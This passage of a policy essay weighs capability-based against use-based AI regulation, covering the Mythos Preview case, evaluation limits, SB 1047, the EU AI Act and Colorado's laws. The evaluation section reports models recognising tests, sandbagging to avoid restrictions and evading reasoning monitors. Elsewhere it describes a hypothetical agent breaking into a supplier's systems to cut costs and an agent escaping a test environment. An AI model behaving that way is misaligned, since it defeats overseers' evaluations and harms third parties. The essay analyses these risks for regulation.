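Lawmakers could borrow one idea from the frameworks, which is to require stricter safeguards when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards for this reason when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI reasoned similarly about biological risks when it released ChatGPT agent two months later. Under such a rule, a developer would have to produce good evidence of safety to avoid the stricter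 safeguards.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that developers still partly set the criteria by which the AI Office judges them. Companies decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices so that outsiders can see and compare them. Companies would remain free to make the choices, so a company could disclose a lenient threshold and still keep it.

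### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. No law with a capability threshold required this, but the case is the best available test of such a law because a developer claimed that its model had a specific dangerous ability and outsiders then checked the evidence.

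In its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found from public evidence that there was a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws in practice.

Whether Mythos would have crossed a legal threshold depends on which ability the law named, the first of the five decisions. If the law named turning a known flaw into a working attack, a regulator could have applied it with some confidence. If it named finding and exploiting unknown flaws, as in the example at the start of this section, the public evidence would have settled only half the question. Lawmakers drafting a year earlier could easily have treated "hacking" as one ability and left the regulator to argue about which half mattered.

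A model that is better at exploiting software flaws is dangerous even if it finds no new ones. When a software company publishes a repair, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong, then attack users who haven't installed it. A model that writes the attack quickly gives those users less time. A regulator could reasonably have concluded from this that defenders needed early access to the model and that hospitals, banks and power companies needed to install repairs faster. It would have had much weaker grounds for announcing that attackers were about to discover many unknown flaws.

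The seven-month lead also limits what a restriction can achieve. If the earlier trend was a fair guide to other developers' progress, some of them were likely to reach the same level by about November 2026. Holding back one model allows time for repairs but does not keep the ability out of circulation for long.

Timing was the harder problem, because Epoch AI's review came out two months after Anthropic's decision. A regulator that waited for independent confirmation would have acted late. One that relied on Anthropic's word would have been trusting a company with a commercial interest in making its model sound impressive, which is why Epoch AI was asking about hype. If a high score brought legal duties, the same company would have a reason to understate the model's ability. The regulator therefore needs access to the model before release and some power to impose temporary restrictions while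 it runs its own tests.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A capability threshold would treat Mythos Preview and Fable 5 alike because their underlying abilities were similar. The law's duties therefore have to take safeguards into account, or developers would get no legal benefit from building good ones.

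### Why a low score proves little

A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry it out, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with another attempt, a better tool or a clearer instruction. Test results therefore give a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and a law triggered by capability needs an estimate closer to the maximum.

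Suppose a model attempts an attack 100 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the evaluators cannot confidently rule out that rate. A criminal who could make 200 independent attempts at that rate would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluators could make more attempts, but long, realistic hacking tasks are expensive, and a determined attacker may have a bigger budget.

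A model's score depends as much on its tools as on the number of attempts it gets, and better software built around the model can appear months after release, when the official score is already on file. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as lacking a rigorous science of evaluation, and this dependence on tools and attempts is a large part of the reason.

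Safety training can hide ability too. A model that refuses to write an attack scores zero even if it could write one. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published weights, for less than $200. Evaluators therefore need a version of the model that does not refuse. Even then, their result covers only the version they tested, and anyone can modify published weights afterwards.

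Several remedies would narrow the gap between tested and true ability:

- The regulator can specify a minimum effort, including the tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the people running the test. The EU's Code asks companies to work at least as hard at this as a likely misuser would.
- Duties can begin below the level that worries lawmakers. Google DeepMind does something similar with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.
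- The developer can repeat the tests at fixed intervals and whenever better tools become available.
- If the regulator gets a higher score with the methods the company says it used, the regulator's score can prevail, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

These remedies cost money and will put some harmless models over the threshold. They also assume that the model is trying.

### When the model recognises the test

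Models increasingly recognize that they are being tested. Test scenarios often have telltale features, such as invented company names, conveniently placed passwords or moral dilemmas that would not arise at work. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a developer's published report on a new model's tests) says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one automated set of tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra and found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card as quoted by *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

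The 13% is also a minimum, since it includes only the occasions when the model stated its suspicion. A model that recognises a test may still try its best, for example by simply solving the problems in a programming benchmark. Recognition most undermines tests of propensity, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. For a capability threshold, the danger is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A model might do this because its developer trained it to, or because it had learned that high scores on certain tests lead to restrictions.

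Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, or by replaying actual users' requests with the personal details removed. They can also train the model briefly on the dangerous task. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably already had the ability. A third method is to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of this activity in Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved worse in some cases. All of these methods require deep access, which is a practical argument for the Commission's power to demand access to a model's weights as well as its chat interface.

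None of them yet gives a regulator a reliable correction, such as a number of points to add to the score. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is still good evidence of the capability even if the model recognised the test, but a low score from a model that often recognises tests deserves less trust than the same score from a weaker model.

### The incentive not to test

If a bad result brings expensive duties, the easiest way to avoid them is to test less thoroughly. Without falsifying anything, a company can choose an easy test, give the evaluators a week instead of a month, or postpone studying biological risks until after release.

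Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks because customers compare them, and that a company that trained its model to do badly would hurt its reputation. This is convincing for mathematics and programming, but not for tests of weapons knowledge, where customers aren't looking for the highest score. The study's other safeguards are more useful for those tests: a ban on training models on the test questions, hidden questions that only the regulator holds, and reports from whistleblowers.

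A more direct solution is to require testing before anyone knows the result. The law can use compute or the developer's size as a first filter to decide which models must be tested. It can then treat a missing or inadequate test as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic treated Opus 4 when it could not rule out the danger. A company that failed to test properly would face duties at least as heavy as if its model had tested badly, so the easiest way to avoid the heavier duties would be to run a good test.

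Lawmakers can also protect people who find and report dangers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, or legal protection, for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They find that compliance with mandatory reporting of harmful events is sometimes poor in other fields, and that such reporting may work better when combined with a safe harbour for those who report. American aviation offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who voluntarily report safety problems. An AI law could similarly exempt developers from fines for dangers they find and promptly report. Developers should still have to deal with those dangers, or a company could report a weapons risk and release the model unchanged.

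The remaining gap is cheaply trained models from small developers, which no first filter requires anyone to test. If such a model is on sale or its weights are public, a regulator can obtain it and run its own tests. In the EU, the Commission could then use its designation power based on the results. If the developer only uses the model internally, the regulator may not know it exists.

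## What is the case for regulating only harmful uses?

Many computer scientists and investors think lawmakers should regulate how AI is used, rather than try to identify dangerous models through compute thresholds or capability tests. They would let developers train and release any model, and apply the law when somebody does harm with one or uses it where mistakes are serious, as in medicine or lending. Several separate arguments support this position, and some of its best-known defenders also accept a few rules for developers.

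### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline at work. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

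Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. A propagandist could ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, like the email scanners that already block phishing. They also want any company that hosts a model to watch for misuse and report it. An investigator who can review hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model answering one of them.

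This argument depends on the user having information that the model lacks. That is common in misuse, the essay's main subject, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their point is weaker for accidents and other failures. It has little force when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment unprompted, because no user is hiding a purpose from the agent.

Some of their evidence is also dated. In 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, and that the hard parts of making a bioweapon were in the laboratory. The laboratory work is still hard, but both judgements look less certain after Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Mythos Preview.

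Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket conclusion. Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment context, and that choosing between them takes judgement. This seems right, since a model that cannot write a working attack on a hospital's software is safer in every context than one that can. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to test new models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Those tests have to happen before attackers get the model, and a law that applied only once a model was in use would not require them.

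### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, thinks governments should regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology. In his statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he compares an AI model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can drive a car and a 2-horsepower motor can drive a blender, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. Governments regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors.

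Ng would make the rules for applications stricter as their reach grows. A chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100 users, and the chatbot's owner can more easily afford lawyers. Ng would also require the largest platforms to give government agencies, academics and journalists information about their effects.

The comparison with motors is persuasive when a model does only a small part of the dangerous work, but it weakens as the model can do more of that work alone. A motor is a small part of a guided bomb, and the builder still needs the explosive, the guidance system and the skill to assemble them. A model that finds a flaw in a power company's software and writes the attack has done most of the job, and the user may have contributed only a request.

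Listing the dangerous applications is difficult too. Speaking about the more extreme risks, Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT and that regulating each one would be a losing game of whac-a-mole, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, makes a similar reply to Nvidia and IBM, which have suggested that sector regulators handle AI in their own fields, such as airlines and medicine. A model that evades its developer's control may not fall under any of them.

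Ng considers that last danger tiny, putting the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying the three gives at most 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng calls the estimate hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and the method is useful for finding where people disagree. But the second and third figures must be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. A system capable of threatening humanity would probably also be good at hiding from other systems, and those systems might share its faults if developers had trained them in similar ways. Raising the second and third figures to 1 in 4 would make the result 1 in 16,000.

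Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a related case to the Senate. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) describes AI, like the microprocessor and the internet, as a foundation for uses that nobody can fully predict, some of them bad. He argued that sharing models openly lets more people find and fix their weaknesses. But he also accepted that some models should stay closed, and he welcomed transparency requirements and red-teaming standards, so his testimony is not a case for regulating uses alone.

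LeCun was blunter in June 2026, when he compared a US move to block foreigners from two Anthropic models to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). Forlini (2026) gives his view of extinction risk in its headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul that October, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Jets are a poor example for opponents of rules on models, because aviation authorities certify a new airliner before it carries passengers.

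### Where the law can get hold of software

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an early 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum, argues that because software spreads, governments can enforce rules only where AI affects the real world. A hospital or a bank has an address and usually a licence it could lose, while a file of model weights has neither.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks no country can control which AI capabilities exist in the world. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) notes that anyone can copy a weight file in seconds, that researchers publish their methods, and that from outside, a computer cluster training a model looks much like one forecasting the weather. A laboratory that disliked its regulator could move abroad or publish its weights. Koonin regards rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending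 and medical diagnosis as workable and already under way.

Models are easy to copy, which is also a reason to act before they are released. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no authority can recall them, and a government can no longer deal with a single owner. The most advanced models also come from few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms can build them, which is hard to reconcile with Koonin's remark that a credit card and a cloud account are enough, though that remark may be true of smaller models.

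Enforcement at the point of use works best against organisations that want to stay in business, and worst against anonymous criminals and foreign governments, who are the most likely to use a model for an attack. Koonin would supplement this enforcement with a fairly demanding rule for developers. American frontier laboratories would have to keep records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, which could require them to reduce risks before a crisis.

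### Laws that already forbid the harm

Fraud is illegal whether the criminal writes the letters by hand or has a model write them. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, draws an analogy with hammers, saying that the law punishes someone who injures a person with one but has no separate regime for how manufacturers make them. It adds that rules based on the mathematics of a model would not change whether a criminal who uses AI is liable. The firm would profit from lighter rules, but its observation is correct and a good reason not to create a new offence for every existing crime committed with AI.

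Existing law is harder to apply when no person intended the crime. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its software bill, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to change the prices. Most serious offences require intent or something close to it, and neither the company nor the developer wanted a break-in. The supplier could still sue for negligence, but it would have to show who failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company could not see the fault in the agent and the developer did not know about the task.

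Lawsuits have other limits. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski 2023), a law review article, describes AI's well-known risks as a challenge for the traditional liability model. Its companion piece in Lawfare, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, explains that AI harms tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, their causes are hard to prove, and some are still only risks of future injury. If a screening tool unfairly rejected one applicant in 50 at thousands of companies, each victim would have lost a single interview. Few would know that software was responsible, and each would have to prove that the job had not simply gone to a better candidate. The total harm could be enormous even if no victim had a lawsuit worth bringing.

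Regulating risk in advance brings problems known from other fields, so Kaminski does not conclude that it is simply better. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their own approach leaves a gap, because the law has no tool to make developers bear some of the cost of harmful uses. They think developers morally ought to do so, since developers profit from the good uses.

### Stoica's comparison with people

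Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI should be regulated the way people are. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, points out that everyone is capable of crime, but rather than lock everyone up as a precaution, society prohibits certain acts, holds people accountable for the harm they cause and maintains institutions to watch over them. Stoica thinks regulators should likewise hold AI systems accountable for what they do, but are instead trying to contain their capabilities.

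An ordinary consumer product does only a few things, so a laboratory can test them before sale. An AI agent can take on almost any task, with many tools and in many settings. To certify it in advance, a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful combination of task, tools and setting, including those involving tools that did not exist at the time of testing. Stoica considers this practically impossible and expects it to get harder as AI behaves more like people do.

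This criticism also applies to the EU's AI Act, one of the main use-based laws. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" system in the EU, it has to document that the system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance, judged against an intended purpose the company defined at the start. The Act also requires monitoring after sale, but Stoica objects that it relies mainly on requirements that apply before sale. A list of uses can therefore have the same weakness as a test of capabilities, because both depend on a forecast of what the system will do.

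Stoica's alternative is an "AI Safety Management System" built on continuous evaluation:

- Independent assessors would study how systems behave in the real world. Tests before release would remain as a baseline.
- Regulation would target demonstrable harms. Whatever is illegal for a person would stay illegal when an AI system does it or helps with it, and regulation would go no further.
- Obligations would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure to the public. Companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get legal protection.

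The proposal is less permissive than the headline suggests. It keeps some testing before release, and its obligations would apply to a highly autonomous system that had not yet harmed anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the promise to regulate only conduct that is illegal for humans, since autonomy alone is not illegal. Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that ranks AI models by people's votes on their answers, and so has a commercial interest in continuous evaluation.

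### Activities that need permission first

Most rules on models are more like licensing than prison, because a developer that has to test a model, write a report and protect the weights can still train and sell it. Society requires licences even from people who have done nothing wrong. Pilots, for example, have to train, pass examinations and meet medical standards before carrying passengers. Stoica partly agrees, noting that driving, medicine and the operation of critical infrastructure all combine "baseline qualifications" with rules about outcomes.

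Supporters of use-based rules can fairly reply that a pilot's licence covers the activity of flying, and that the state doesn't require one from everybody with good eyesight and quick reactions. On this reading, the equivalent for AI is a licence to diagnose patients or control a power station, regardless of which model is used.

Explosives are harder for supporters of regulating only harmful uses to explain. In the United States, a person needs a federal licence or permit to buy explosives, even for a peaceful purpose such as breaking rock in a quarry. The seller cannot tell whether a buyer is planning a bombing, and after an explosion it is too late to find out. The law therefore controls who may have explosives, and the intended use is only one of the criteria. This is much closer to a capability threshold, and it makes sense when a harm is sudden and severe and intentions are hard to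 check.

Most models could not do damage on the scale of dynamite, and requiring a permit for every chatbot would be absurd. The dynamite example supports advance control of the few models that could, but regulators would have to identify those models, which is difficult.

People also differ from AI systems in ways that weaken Stoica's analogy. One dishonest accountant can cheat only a limited number of clients, while a developer can run a million copies of a model with the same fault before anyone notices the first case. Society also has long experience of what people want and fear. It is also unclear whether a legal penalty could deter an AI system.

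### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. This incentive fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, in which case economists call the company judgment-proof.

Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the start-up's expected loss is only $1 million because it can lose no more than its own value. A $5 million safeguard that removed the danger would prevent twenty times its cost in expected damage, yet the start-up would save money by not buying it. Any company facing a possible loss well above its assets has the same incentive.

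A legislature could make developers buy insurance, as most countries do with drivers. Insurers would charge careless developers more, and victims could collect from the insurer. But insurers set prices using records of past accidents, and there is no such record for large AI disasters. Insurers also cap what they will pay. The United States requires the owners of nuclear power stations to carry insurance and to share the cost of a very large accident, but it still requires them to get a licence before they start a reactor.

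Even a solvent defendant can't make up for deaths on a large scale. The case for relying on liability is therefore strongest for frequent, moderate harms that victims can trace, such as false information from a chatbot about a refund, and weakest for the rare disasters that most worry supporters of rules on models.

### Who bears the cost of rules on models

Others objected before David Sacks that rules on models favour rich laboratories. Jeremy Howard, who develops open AI tools, argued that a model's maker cannot prevent all harmful uses, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator cannot (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said that if the law made such companies liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would build general tools. Ng suspects that some large companies talk up the dangers of AI in the hope of getting licensing and reporting rules that keep out competitors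 and open-source software.

A threshold can exempt small developers, as Marcus replied in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. The bill's strictest rules did not apply to training runs costing less than $100 million, which spared nearly all academic research and most start-ups.

Exempting small firms does not fully answer LeCun's objection, which The Nation (2024) quotes from the same dispute. LeCun predicted that Meta would be fine and that AI start-ups would "just die", because they depend on open models that somebody else has paid to train. If the threat of liability persuaded Meta to stop publishing its weights, start-ups would lose those models even if they were exempt themselves. How likely Meta was to stop depended on what the bill required of it.

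Use-based rules also have compliance costs. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* raises the objection that such rules sound friendlier to the market but often cover far more businesses than rules on models.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year from 2027.

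The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. That clause covered crimes by an AI system that no human intended. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

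Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have used the model that way or released it. These rules would have covered a coding agent used inside the developer's own offices, unlike a law that applies only from release. Developers would also have had to give the state an independent audit every year and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

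The attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, compared with a critical harm of $500 million or more. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

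These terms were milder than some critics suggested. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng attacked an earlier draft for making developers liable whenever somebody used their model for great harm, which no developer could prevent. The final text required developers to take reasonable care. The duty to shut down a model covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have needed a switch for copies that other people had downloaded. LeCun's fear was exaggerated but had some basis, because the testing procedure had to cover how others might modify the model. That is a real burden for a company that publishes its weights and cannot control what others do with them.

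Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it, Fortune (2024) reported. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk and Anthropic gave it cautious support. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had opposed the bill before it was amended. The legislature passed the bill in late August, which Kohler and Klaus (2024) described as a bipartisan feat that had eluded Congress.

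Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for applying strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

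The first objection has held up well, since the bill would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. But the objection supports covering more models, or choosing them by capability, rather than regulating only uses.

Newsom's complaint about deployment context is weaker. SB 1047 placed its main duties on developers, so a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would not have had to file anything. The contexts Newsom listed, such as critical decisions and sensitive data, are typical of hospitals, banks and employers. Someone using a model to design a pathogen at home makes no such decisions and may not need sensitive data, so a law built around those contexts would have missed most of the disasters the bill was meant to prevent.

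In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He then sought advice from a group of researchers led by Li, whom Fortune described as a vocal opponent of SB 1047.

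Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. The California Governor's Office describes the law as a response to the expert group's recommendations in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Tjan's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* (2025) explains that the law still has a computing threshold. It lacks the earlier bill's yearly audits and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Newsom criticised the threshold in 2024 but accepted it in 2025 once the duties were lighter, which suggests that the burden on developers had been the larger obstacle.

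## How have use-based AI laws worked in practice?

The European Union and Colorado both passed broad laws on risky uses of AI in 2024. Neither law's main duties for those uses had taken effect by December 2026. The EU has postponed them until December 2027. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect and replaced it with a lighter one that begins in January 2027. Some narrower rules are already in force, including New York City's law on hiring software and China's rules on AI services open to the public.

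### The EU's tiers of use

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses outright. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to read employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason, or to build facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The Act originally had eight bans and now has ten.

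High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. Some involve products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, where AI performs a safety function. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts, and elections. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk. A program that only converts job applications into a standard format would usually be exempt, but one that profiles the applicants always counts as high-risk. The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt and must document its reasoning in case an authority asks.

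The provider of a high-risk system must check it before sale and monitor it afterwards. The provider must also manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

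Most duties under the *EU AI Act* (2024) depend on the system's intended purpose, which is determined by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that advertises software for ranking job applicants therefore can't avoid the duties by calling it an office assistant in the manual. The purpose also determines what the provider has to test. If the software is meant to rank applicants to German banks, the provider has to show that it works for the people who apply to those banks, but doesn't have to test it for unrelated uses.

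### A model with no single purpose

This approach doesn't suit a general-purpose model. Its developer may accurately describe it as useful for writing, programming and analysis, any of which could contribute to a high-risk use, such as a hiring decision, or a low-risk one, such as a birthday card. Lawmakers could treat the model as intended for everything it can do, which would make every large model high-risk, or for none of the listed uses, which would leave the developer with no duties. They could also wait until another company gives the model a specific purpose and put the duties on that company.

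For high-risk uses, the AI Act mostly treats a company that changes a system's purpose as its new provider. That is reasonable for a software firm that sells a candidate-ranking service built on somebody else's model, but harsh on a shop manager who pastes 40 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. On a literal reading, the shop has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and must produce technical documentation for a system it knows almost nothing about.

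EU legislators faced a similar difficulty in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Few general image generators are intended for either, so the ban covers more than a system's intended purpose. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, a provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A recital in the official version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves providers free to develop the technical capability itself. The ban therefore adds something close to a capability-based rule,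 with a defence for good safeguards, to a list of forbidden uses.

### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated uses. It had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. National governments started discussing the gap later that year. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, they adopted a joint position that would have extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, with the details to be set later.

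ChatGPT made the question urgent because millions of people were soon using it for schoolwork, legal questions and programming, and it did not belong in any one area of Annex III. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of "foundation models", its term for the large models that such products are built on. Developers would have had to test for foreseeable risks, reduce them and register the model in an EU database, regardless of how their customers used it.

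France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks came from how AI was applied, not from the technology. They wanted model developers to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, with no penalties at first. This was a principled position, much like Andrew Ng's, but there was also an industrial motive. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI and had lobbied against strict rules on models. Supporters replied that without the rules, small European firms would be responsible for faults in American models that those firms could not see or repair.

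The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, and the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The three governments got part of what they wanted, because developers can show compliance by following a code of practice.

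The EU's experience is fairly strong evidence against regulating uses alone. The EU had committed to that approach more fully than any other large jurisdiction, and gave it up once a general-purpose product became popular. The duties on models were added later but took effect first, in August 2025. The high-risk duties from the 2021 draft will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

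### The postponement of 2026

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days before that and changed the timetable:

| Rules | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
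| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that assess and supervise these systems. These problems made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cobalt notes that the AI Act's transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, kept their start date of 2 August 2026.

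High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without the software having to meet the requirements.

The delay shows how much has to be ready before the duties can work, though it doesn't prove that they are misguided. Providers of everything from exam-marking software to border-control systems need standards to follow, and 27 countries need competent supervisors, whereas the EU needed one code of practice and one regulator for its rules on models.

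### Colorado's two laws

Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers had to assess their systems' impact every year. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and the law drew heavy criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court.

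Colorado legislators then quickly replaced the 2024 law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

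The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care and yearly impact assessments in Colorado's earlier AI Act, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It applies to software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. This includes software that ranks job candidates if the ranking affects who gets the job, but not software used for clerical tasks.

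A deployer will have to tell people that it uses such software. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix any fixable problem before facing enforcement.

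Colorado's new AI law does not apply yet. As of early December 2026, only older laws, such as those against discrimination, protect Coloradans turned down by an algorithm. The attorney general's office was still working on the detailed rules in the autumn. The AI company xAI is challenging the state in court, which could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

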